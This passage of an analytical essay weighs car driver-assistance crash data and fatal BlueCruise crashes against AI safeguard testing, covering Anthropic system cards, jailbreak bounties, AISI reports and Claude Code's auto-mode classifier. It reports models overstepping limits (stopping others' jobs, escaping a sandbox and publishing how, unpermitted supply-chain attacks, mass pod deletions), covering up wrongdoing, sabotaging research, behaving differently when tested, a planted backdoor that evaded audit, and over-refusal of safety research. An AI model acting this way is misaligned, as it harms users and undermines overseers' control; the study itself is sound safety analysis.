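| With ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

An increase in the crash reduction from 54% to 62% would mean that partial automation prevented about a sixth of the remaining crashes. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention also had 44% fewer lane departure crashes than Rogues without either.

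But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on, and where ProPILOT's lane centring works only behind another vehicle if the car is going below 37 mph. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore have made them safer.

Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a premium package, and the cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. The differences in crash rates were also largest in the dark. IIHS estimates that, compared with poor headlights, acceptable ones prevent about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night. That effect is too small to explain a 44% fall in lane departures, so the people who bought the expensive version may also have been more careful drivers.

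The BMWs with partial automation also had a more advanced front crash prevention system. Cicchino could not separate the effects of the two, so she looked only at lane departures, where partial automation made no significant difference. The PARTS results were similar. Compared with cars that had neither feature, cars with lane keeping, which steers only when the car starts to drift, had 5% fewer single-vehicle road departures, and cars that also had continuous lane centring had 4% fewer.

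IIHS concludes that partial automation is a convenience feature, like power windows. The records don't show that it makes cars more dangerous, but a moderate added hazard would be easy to miss in them. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles and it doubled the crash rate on those miles, total crashes would rise by only 10%. Better headlights and more careful owners could hide a rise of that size.

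### Could the screen cancel the benefit?

Suppose a safeguard reduces crashes by a share r. The rise in underlying danger that would bring them back to the old level is

break-even rise = 1 / (1 − r) − 1

With Mazda's largest package, 61 of every 100 property claims remain, so claims would have to rise by 64% to return to 100. With AEB alone, 87 remain, so a 15% rise would return them to 100. Toyota's 4Runner got front AEB, so the 15% figure probably fits it better.

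The 49% reduction found by PARTS seems to allow crash risk to rise even more, by 96%, before cancelling the benefit. But this counts only front-to-rear crashes. To include every kind of crash, we need to know how many of them AEB could have prevented.

In the PARTS mileage study, cars without AEB ran into the vehicle ahead about 0.22 times per million miles, and all the cars studied were in crashes of any kind about 2.17 times per million miles. So a car hits the vehicle ahead in roughly 10% of its crashes. AEB prevents about half of those, or roughly 5% of all crashes, so a rise of about 5% in all crashes would cancel that reduction.

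The benefit is larger if every car has automatic emergency braking (AEB). Other vehicles hit the cars without AEB from behind about 0.44 times per million miles. Counting both these crashes and those in which the cars hit another vehicle from behind, about 30% of crashes are front-to-rear. If every car had AEB, about half of these would disappear, total crashes would fall by 15%, and the break-even rise would be 18%.

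| Benefit | Reduction | Rise that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear crashes, AEB | 49% | 96% |
| Property claims, largest Mazda package | 39% | 64% |
| Property claims, AEB alone | 13% | 15% |
| All crashes, if every car has AEB | about 15% | about 18% |
| All crashes, if only this car has AEB | about 5% | about 5% |

The last two rows could easily be off by a few points. The overall crash rate mixes cars with and without AEB, and PARTS counted a crash as front-to-rear only if exactly two vehicles were involved. The table also counts a crash that dents a bumper the same as one that kills someone.

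Whether a screen could do this much damage depends on how long people use it and how dangerous it is while they do. Suppose a new screen takes up an extra 2% of driving time. It would have to make driving 3.5 times as dangerous during that time to raise all crashes by 5%, and 33 times as dangerous to raise them by 64%. So a bigger screen could plausibly cancel the benefit automatic braking gives the first owners who have it, but it is very unlikely to cancel a benefit as large as that of Mazda's full package.

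These figures are only thresholds. The PARTS and HLDI researchers sorted cars by their safety equipment and did not compare different touchscreens. If the Mazdas with the largest package also had more distracting screens, the 39% drop in claims is already the net effect of both. The records cannot separate the effects of two features that always come together, so the safeguards might have cut claims by 45% while the screen raised them by 11%, or cut them by 39% while the screen had no effect.

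Even the combined effect is hard to see in the PARTS study. The researchers adjusted for model year, which would remove from the estimate much of the harm from screens that grew across the whole industry. They also adjusted for whether the police had recorded the driver as distracted, which makes sense for measuring the effect of brakes but could hide some of the crashes that screens cause.

HLDI tested one kind of display in the Mazdas, a head-up display that projects speed and directions onto the windshield. It was associated with a modest reduction in claims, slightly smaller than the roughly 10% reduction in property claims with blind spot detection. But drivers can use a head-up display without looking down or touching it, so the result may not carry over to a touchscreen.

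PARTS found no clear difference in how well AEB worked for drivers recorded as distracted and for everyone else. This is encouraging because distracted drivers need AEB most, but the statistical test could have missed a small difference, and police often don't know what a driver was looking at.

A better study would use models that got a new screen in one year and new brakes in another. The 4Runner got both in 2020, so comparing the 2019 and 2020 versions would show their combined effect per mile, which is most of what a buyer needs to know. The 4Runner is among the 168 models in the PARTS data, but to keep the companies anonymous, PARTS publishes results only for groups of models from at least three carmakers.

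Axios reports that US traffic deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, to an estimated 36,640. We can't tell from this national figure whether new cars' safeguards outweigh their distractions, because most cars on the road are not new and driving habits have changed a lot since the pandemic.

### When the safeguard is too weak for the capability

In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph on a Texas interstate hit a Honda stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It also had automatic emergency braking and a camera that monitored the driver's eyes. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

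The driver's eyes were on the car's central screen for most of the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The camera system warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In the final 30 seconds, the driver received two warnings and looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. Under Euro NCAP's newer rule, which adds up repeated glances, looking away for a total of 10 seconds would have been enough for a warning.

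AEB didn't activate. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of sensors to recognise a stationary vehicle confidently at highway speed in the dark. The car's capability simply went much faster than its safeguards could handle:

| Feature of the 2022 Mach-E | Speed |
|---|---|
| BlueCruise with hands on the wheel | Up to 113 mph |
| Hands-free BlueCruise | Up to 80 mph |
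| Adaptive cruise control slows for stationary vehicles | Up to 65 mph |
| AEB tested against a stopped car in Europe | Up to about 50 mph |
| AEB tested against a stopped car in the US | Up to 25 mph |

A lower average crash rate is weak evidence that a safety feature offsets the risks of a new capability. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can halve front-to-rear crashes overall without preventing any in the situation where the driver relies on it most.

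A week after the Texas crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed both drivers. It was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position, the camera system classified a person looking at the phone as looking through the windshield.

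The NTSB attributed both drivers' distraction to overreliance on the automation, which is close to risk compensation. It also cited an IIHS survey in which owners of three makes of car said they were more likely to do other things while using partial automation, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving normally. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

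We can't tell from two crashes whether BlueCruise raises the death rate. We would need to know how many miles people drove with it and how many crashes it prevented, and the NTSB found that carmakers don't even learn of every crash. The investigation does show how a bundle of automation and safety features can fail. The automation gave the driver time to use the screen, and neither the eye-tracking camera nor the brakes prevented the crash.

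The NTSB asked Ford to keep AEB switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, limit speeding and detect repeated short glances. Ford replied that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as quoted by ArcaMax. Ford's reply can be consistent with the NTSB's requests, because a safeguard can work as designed and still be too weak. NHTSA has opened a separate engineering analysis, which lists four crashes and three deaths. The analysis was still under way in March 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026).

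Tesla's Autopilot, with its steering wheel sensor, had similar problems earlier. The NTSB found that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip that ended in a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and that it detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. In a later crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on a phone. NHTSA investigated whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive, and a recall followed in December 2023, according to CBT News' *NHTSA opens initial investigation into Ford BlueCruise*. Axios reported that by April 2026 the agency was escalating an investigation of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software after a series of crashes.

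Better automatic emergency braking (AEB) may close some of the gap. From September 2029, a US rule will require AEB in most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a system just meeting this standard had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, the Ford in the Texas crash would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. The estimated chance of a serious or fatal injury would have fallen from about 76% to less than 1%. Carmakers could offset some of this gain by allowing hands-free driving at higher speeds, so the NTSB also wants to limit the speeds at which the automation works.

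### Drivers who switch the safeguards off

A safeguard can't help if the driver has turned it off. PARTS knew which features each car had when it left the factory, but not whether they were on when it crashed. IIHS says that most drivers leave features such as AEB on all the time because they rarely notice them. Lane keeping intervenes more often. PARTS suspects that drivers switch it off, especially in older models, and that this partly explains why lane keeping showed weak results.

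If half of drivers had turned lane keeping off, the measured 5% reduction would mean a reduction of about 10% for those who left it on. A carmaker deciding how to improve the system needs the 10% figure, but the 5% figure is the right one for judging net safety because it includes drivers who find the safeguard annoying and turn it off.

Drivers could turn off Ford's automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, although the braking system turns back on each time the car starts. Neither driver in the two fatal crashes had turned it off, but the NTSB objected to a design that let people use BlueCruise without it.

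### Cars without a driver

Waymo's robotaxis don't rely on a person to keep watching a machine that seldom needs help, which is the hardest part of partial automation. Judging their safety still requires a fair comparison with human drivers. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo researchers, uses police-reported crashes to build one.

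A robotaxi could look far safer or far more dangerous than human drivers, depending on the benchmark. The PARTS mileage paper cites a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco who had 64.9 crashes per million miles, about 30 times the rate in PARTS's own data. Those drivers were mostly young men on city streets, and PARTS counted only crashes that the police had recorded.

PARTS also describes a 2024 comparison of Waymo's crashes with benchmarks for human drivers, in which Kusano and colleagues adjusted for crashes that go unreported. Such comparisons are difficult because robotaxis drive only in limited conditions and have different crash-reporting thresholds from ordinary cars.

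If robotaxis had, for example, 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than the human drivers they replaced, they could drive five times as many miles before the number of injury crashes returned to its old level.

A fair comparison with human drivers would measure all the car's features together, so nobody would have to work out how much of the benefit came from the brakes and how much from the automation. A passenger who looks at a screen during the trip doesn't make the car more likely to crash.

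## Tests of AI safeguards before release

AI developers can test a model before any outsider uses it, whereas crash records exist only once people have driven a car. Developers measure what the model can do, how often it misbehaves without being asked to, and how often its safeguards stop a harmful request. They publish many of the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

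### What developers measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of both ability and safeguards, in which testers told the model to run a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting. A version with reduced safety training met 59.5% of the test's success criteria, compared with 54.4% for the equivalent version of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. With its full training, Mythos Preview scored close to zero because it generally refused from the start.

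A model's ability is hard to measure exactly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that scores change when testers give a model more computing power. It also found models cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability, so scores can be too high as well as too low.

The other measurements for Mythos Preview were mostly better than for Opus 4.6, but not all of them:

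| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses malicious coding requests | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Refuses malicious requests when operating a computer | 87.1% | 93.8% (within the margin of error) |
| Completes harmless or dual-use coding requests | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Refuses to help with legitimate AI safety research | 12% | 18% |
| Continues sabotaging research when the record shows it has already begun | 3% | 7–12% (unreleased versions) |

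The share of malicious coding requests that got through fell by a factor of five, from 16.7% to 3.3%. If people sent the new model five times as many malicious requests, it would carry out as many as the old one did, and it would do more damage if it were better at coding.

### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", meaning it acted as the company intended more reliably than earlier models did. The company also thought Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners, probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

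Anthropic compared the model to a mountaineering guide to explain how both could be true. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs, and that guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts of the mountain.

The comparison fits the four factors of the accounting rule for net safety:

| Factor | Seasoned guide | Mythos Preview |
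|---|---|---|
| Uses | Leads more difficult climbs | Does more work, with more access |
| Chance of a hazardous event per use | Makes fewer mistakes | Misbehaves less often |
| Severity | Falls happen in worse places | Mistakes do more damage, especially in cybersecurity |
| Share not stopped | Help is further away | Its methods are harder to follow, and people watch it less |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model misbehaves half as often per task. People give it 50% more tasks, each failure does 50% more damage, and the share of failures that nobody catches rises by 20%. Harm is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.35 times the old level, so three modest increases together more than cancel the halved failure rate.

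Some of this is risk compensation. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview unusually reliable, so they gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. But they would probably have given a more capable model more work even if it had been no safer, and the company doesn't separate the two motives.

In Cappelen and colleagues' argument, chalk helps a doomed climber get higher without making her any less likely to fall. A good guide does prevent some falls, but clients end up safer only if the guide prevents more falls than the riskier climbs add.

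### How Anthropic reached its rating

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day, puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic separately judged how likely the model was to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely the company's monitoring and security were to stop the attempt. It then examined six ways serious harm could happen, such as the model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to an outside computer.

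The rating is a judgement without a probability, so "higher" could mean slightly higher or several times higher. It also covers only part of net safety. Anthropic assessed actions a model takes on its own that could make later catastrophes more likely, and excluded honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. A model that deleted a customer's files by accident would barely affect the rating. The assessment also excluded use by outside customers, because so few had access.

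Within those limits, the company's conclusion follows the guide's logic. The company expects that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would get a higher risk rating, so it concludes that protections have to improve faster than before.

### Incidents that the early tests missed

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of an early version of Mythos Preview before most of its staff could use it, the first time it had done so. The review found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and staff began using the model on February 24, 2026.

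A few dozen significant incidents followed. When a researcher asked the model to stop one test job, it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, a tester told it to break out of a restricted computer. It did, and then posted details of how it escaped on public websites without being asked. Nearly all the incidents, including the worst, involved earlier versions than the one partners received.

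Anthropic admits it did not know how risky early versions of the model were when it first let staff use them. In tests that looked only at the model's tendencies, even these versions seemed safer than Opus 4.6. But the automated tester had trouble imitating very long work sessions, and the small group of people with access couldn't try as many situations as the whole staff later did.

Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in any test of practical size. Anthropic's monitoring found clear attempts by early versions to cover up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. The company's main behavioural test has about 2,300 sessions per model. If something happens once in a million sessions, a random sample of 2,300 has only a 0.2% chance of including it. If such a sample shows no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.13%, or 1,300 in a million.

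Anthropic picks test situations that are likely to provoke misbehaviour. This makes rare faults easier to find, but the results can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use. The same is true of a test Anthropic built after the incidents, which tempted the model to take destructive shortcuts under time pressure. The final version of the model took them 0.3% of the time.

### Whether good scores reflect surface training

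After the incidents, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised the model for giving itself extra access, destroying things or going beyond what the user wanted. The final version behaved better, but it may have learned only to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that people test for, while its wider tendencies stayed the same.

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that looking highly aligned and being highly aligned are related but very distinct. Mowshowitz thinks a model this capable was almost bound to look aligned, because it had the ability and every incentive to do so. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic's process would find a dangerous model "up to a point", since a severe problem would be very hard to disguise across so much data.

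Anthropic took several precautions against surface training. It kept its alignment tests out of the training data and made the new exercises unlike both the tests and the real settings where the problem had appeared. Any improvement in those settings therefore had to come from the model generalizing what it had learned. The exercises also did not reward the model for finishing the task, because such a reward might have taught it to misbehave more discreetly.

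A technical error partly defeated the precaution of hiding the model's private reasoning from the program that assigned rewards, exposing the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Rewards assigned this way can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, and Anthropic doesn't know how much effect they had.

The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers found signs in its internal activity that it was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of sessions. When they suppressed those signs, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more often, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. The scores therefore probably make the model look somewhat safer than it is, though this experiment gives no sign of large-scale pretence.

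In a more worrying result, Anthropic's alignment audit failed to detect a model that the company had deliberately trained to start putting bugs into code only after extended use under particular conditions. The company's monitoring of models in use did detect the bug-planting, so monitoring can catch things that an audit before release misses. Audits had done better in earlier exercises, including one in which an automated audit working alone found the planted quirk in 7 out of 10 models.

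### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra classifiers that block risky requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports a less consistent improvement than the one for Mythos Preview:

| Measure | Result for the new model |
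|---|---|
| Working attacks in a test on the Firefox browser, safeguards off | 88%, up from 71% for Mythos Preview and 9% for Opus 4.8 |
| Resistance to hidden instructions, on an outside benchmark | Best result so far |
| Overall alignment tests | Similar to Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview |
| Working around restrictions in internal use | About as often as Mythos Preview |
| Signs of recognising tests | More than in earlier models |
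| Conversations about suicide and self-harm | Worse in some respects |
| Ability to evade monitoring | No better than in earlier models |

Anthropic mostly dealt with the problems in conversations about self-harm by changing the standing instructions the model gets in its chat app. It left its rating of alignment risk unchanged even though the behaviour scores slipped slightly, because the model was only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, the risk rating had gone up even though the behaviour scores had improved.

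General release also added two risks to the assessment. The model could undermine research at other AI developers, or distort decisions inside governments. Anthropic thinks both are unlikely, but it is much less able to monitor what the model does in other organisations than in its own.

Safeguards against cyberattacks improved most clearly. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tries to get a model to complete forbidden cyber tasks, most of them simple enough for earlier models to complete. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

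Multiplying these results by those from the Firefox test gives a rough illustration of the net effect. Opus 4.8 produced a working attack 8.8% of the time, and 57% of forbidden tasks got past its safeguards, giving 5.0%. The new model produced a working attack 88.4% of the time, and 5% of forbidden tasks got past its safeguards, giving 4.4%. The elevenfold improvement in the safeguards therefore only just offsets the tenfold increase in ability. The two tests used different tasks, so the actual risk could have risen or fallen substantially.

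Anthropic's apps send requests that the classifiers catch to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The company found that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Even a perfect classifier would therefore leave the cyber hazard about the same as with the old product, and every request the classifier missed would add to it.

### How outsiders tested the safeguards

Several outside groups tried to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for most or all harmful requests of a given kind, so it is more dangerous than one that works for a single task. Anthropic reports these results for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, or for very similar ones fitted to Opus 4.8:

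| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one approach, and about five on another | One for a difficult task and several for simpler ones, none universal |
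| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

AISI made progress within hours, while bounty hunters found almost nothing in 1,000 hours, partly because the bounty required them to complete whole tasks, which AISI couldn't do reliably either. The bounty hunters also couldn't fully automate their attempts or go back a step after being blocked, as a real attacker might. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time it took doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are.

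The broadest outside evidence is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but for some models and subjects, finding them took its experts longer over time. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes an increase from minutes to several hours, or roughly 40-fold.

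*State of Jailbreaks*, by the AISI researcher Xander Davies (2025), found that the time needed to break some models' safeguards rose by a similar amount, from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Protection was uneven, however, as getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours and getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

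### Whether safeguards have kept up with capabilities

AISI found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, or growing about 70% in six months. A 40-fold increase in jailbreak time is much larger, but the two rates measure different things. Raising the time from 10 minutes to 7 hours deters casual attackers much more than determined ones. An attacker who is willing to spend a week will get through in either case, and can then share the method with people who would never have found it. AISI has since reported that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own is doubling every few months, and that the doubling has become faster.

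Scores on some safety benchmarks rise even when no one has improved a safeguard. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared dozens of models' safety benchmark scores with their general ability. Scores on many of the benchmarks rose closely with ability, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They argued that safety research should aim at goals that can be separated from general ability.

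One of the honesty measures used for Mythos Preview can rise even when a model becomes less likely to express uncertainty about questions it can't answer correctly. It takes the number of factual questions a model gets right and subtracts the number it gets wrong, with no penalty for expressing uncertainty. Suppose an old model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and expresses uncertainty on the other 20. A new model gets 75 right and 20 wrong, and expresses uncertainty on only 5. The score rises from 40 to 55, but when the new model can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, up from 50% for the old one.

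Greater ability can make a model safer. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's better behaviour partly to changes in training and partly to the more powerful model's better judgement. But greater ability also lets the model do more harm when it fails, so a better safety score alone does not show that the overall risk has fallen.

Models don't seem to become more resistant to jailbreaks automatically as they become more capable. Davies found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and attributed the improvements in resistance to engineering work. The progress since 2024 therefore isn't just safetywashing, the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. It also means that a company can release a far more capable model with safeguards that are no harder to break.

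The models' own behaviour hasn't consistently improved either. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became riskier overall even though it misbehaved less often per task, but GPT-6 Astra's rate of misbehaviour also rose in this test.

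The evidence so far suggests that protection against misuse has improved quickly at some companies and for a few dangerous subjects, but it doesn't support the broader claim that safeguards have kept pace with capabilities.

### Exposure and behaviour after launch

Tests before release can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but not how many people will use it, what they will let it do or how closely they will watch it. Suppose a user checks 80% of an old model's actions and catches every mistake among them, so 20% of mistakes get through. If the user trusts the new model more and checks only 40% of its actions, 60% get through. The new model would have to make a third as many mistakes per action for the same number to get through.

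Anthropic asked its Mythos Preview partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. Whether they follow that advice affects net safety at least as directly as a small change in the model's failure rate. Anthropic's internal trials give some idea of what to expect, but its engineers know the model well and work under close monitoring, unlike most customers.

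New kinds of use can also bring out new behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic said its monitoring of Mythos 5 in internal use had found no overtly malicious actions. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. In October AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. In the system card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

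## Human approval compared with automatic checks in AI coding agents

How closely people watch an AI agent can matter as much as how often it makes mistakes. Claude Code's auto mode gives the agent more freedom and shifts much of the monitoring from people to a classifier. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the default on every plan.

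Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, explains what the classifier checks. The agent can read and search files freely, and can edit files inside the project folder because users can review those edits afterwards. Nearly everything else, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages, goes to the classifier. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about what the first one blocked. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together stopped 0.4%.

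The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into approving an action. But the classifier also can't check whether the agent looked up the name of the job it is about to cancel or made it up. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

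### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve hundreds of routine requests tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans, and took this as a sign that many were approving prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all were safe. Automatic reviewers have similar approval rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent Codex approves about 99% of the actions it checks. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) gives a figure of around 96% for the coding tool Cursor.

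How people avoid the prompts is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either run it without permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules covered almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users let Codex run every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything.

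Under manual approval, often nobody checked some users' commands because those users had set broad rules that let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets these rules aside, so its classifier checks commands that those users would never have seen.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic compared people and the classifier on the same commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. No dangerous command could run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

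Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
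|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tool that stopped whenever either the user or the classifier rejected a command would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. This is a rough estimate of how many dangerous commands would be caught if users kept their approval prompts and got the classifier as well, a comparison missing from Anthropic's two launch posts. For obviously dangerous commands, keeping the prompts would have added about half a percentage point to the classifier's catch rate, and perhaps less if users had checked less carefully because they knew about the classifier.

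### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how bad any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm meant a rating of 7 or more out of 10, such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

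### How much extra risk the classifier can absorb

The break-even point is the share of harmful actions that got through before, divided by the share that gets through now. In the experiment, people let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier 11.0%:

86.4 ÷ 11.0 = 7.8

An agent in auto mode could therefore attempt 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as under manual approval before more of them got through. The session data give a much lower limit of 2.6 times (6.3 ÷ 2.4). Both limits assume that the average harmful action does as much damage as before. If that damage doubled because people gave the agent more important work, the limits would halve to 3.9 and 1.3.

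Pull requests rose 25% among business customers who adopted auto mode, which is far below these limits. If dangerous commands rose by the same proportion, harm would still fall by 84% on the experiment's figures and by 52% on the session figures.

Pull requests are a poor measure of exposure to risk, because they count finished changes and the danger comes from the commands an agent runs to produce them. An agent can run hundreds of commands for one pull request, or run commands all night and produce none. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. The engineer often runs three or four sessions at once. At the software company Gusto, people use auto mode to audit logs and compile daily notes, which may never lead to a pull request.

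A count of pull requests also leaves out how much damage one mistake could do. During a long session at Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units that run software in a data centre) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips, but the classifier stopped it. If the classifier had missed that one command, the damage could have been worse than losing a great many files.

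Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase presumably comes from removing the prompts, which lengthens the time between interruptions even if Claude does no more work. The figure therefore doesn't show a ninefold rise in exposure, which would exceed both limits. A better measure would be the number of risky actions the agent attempts per user each week, weighted by the damage they could do, but Anthropic's posts on auto mode don't include one.

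### Weak points in the comparison

Anthropic paid for the experiment and sells the product. The testers also had little to lose from a mistake because they were working on code they didn't own, so it is hard to know how they would behave with their own. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful too.

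Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The percentages in the session data depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions per million under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Users also had to opt in to auto mode at that time, so those who did may have differed from other users in skill or in the work they did. If auto mode sessions were longer, the comparison would make auto mode look worse, because the agent would have more chances to do harm in each session.

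The classifier may also do worse on real mistakes than on obviously dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

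### When the request is vague

An independent test shows that automatic permission checks depend heavily on what the user says. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 128 ordinary maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests did not state their limits. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting another person's files as well, and the automatic checker approved the plan.

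Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%). Codex's checker approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). The Claude Code sample is small, and in repeat runs on the same 24 actions, its checker approved 10 one time and 16 another.

These results differ sharply from the companies' own. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which the agent was overeager, but those were synthetic cases, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Yang and colleagues tested actions that were forbidden only by limits the user had left out. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

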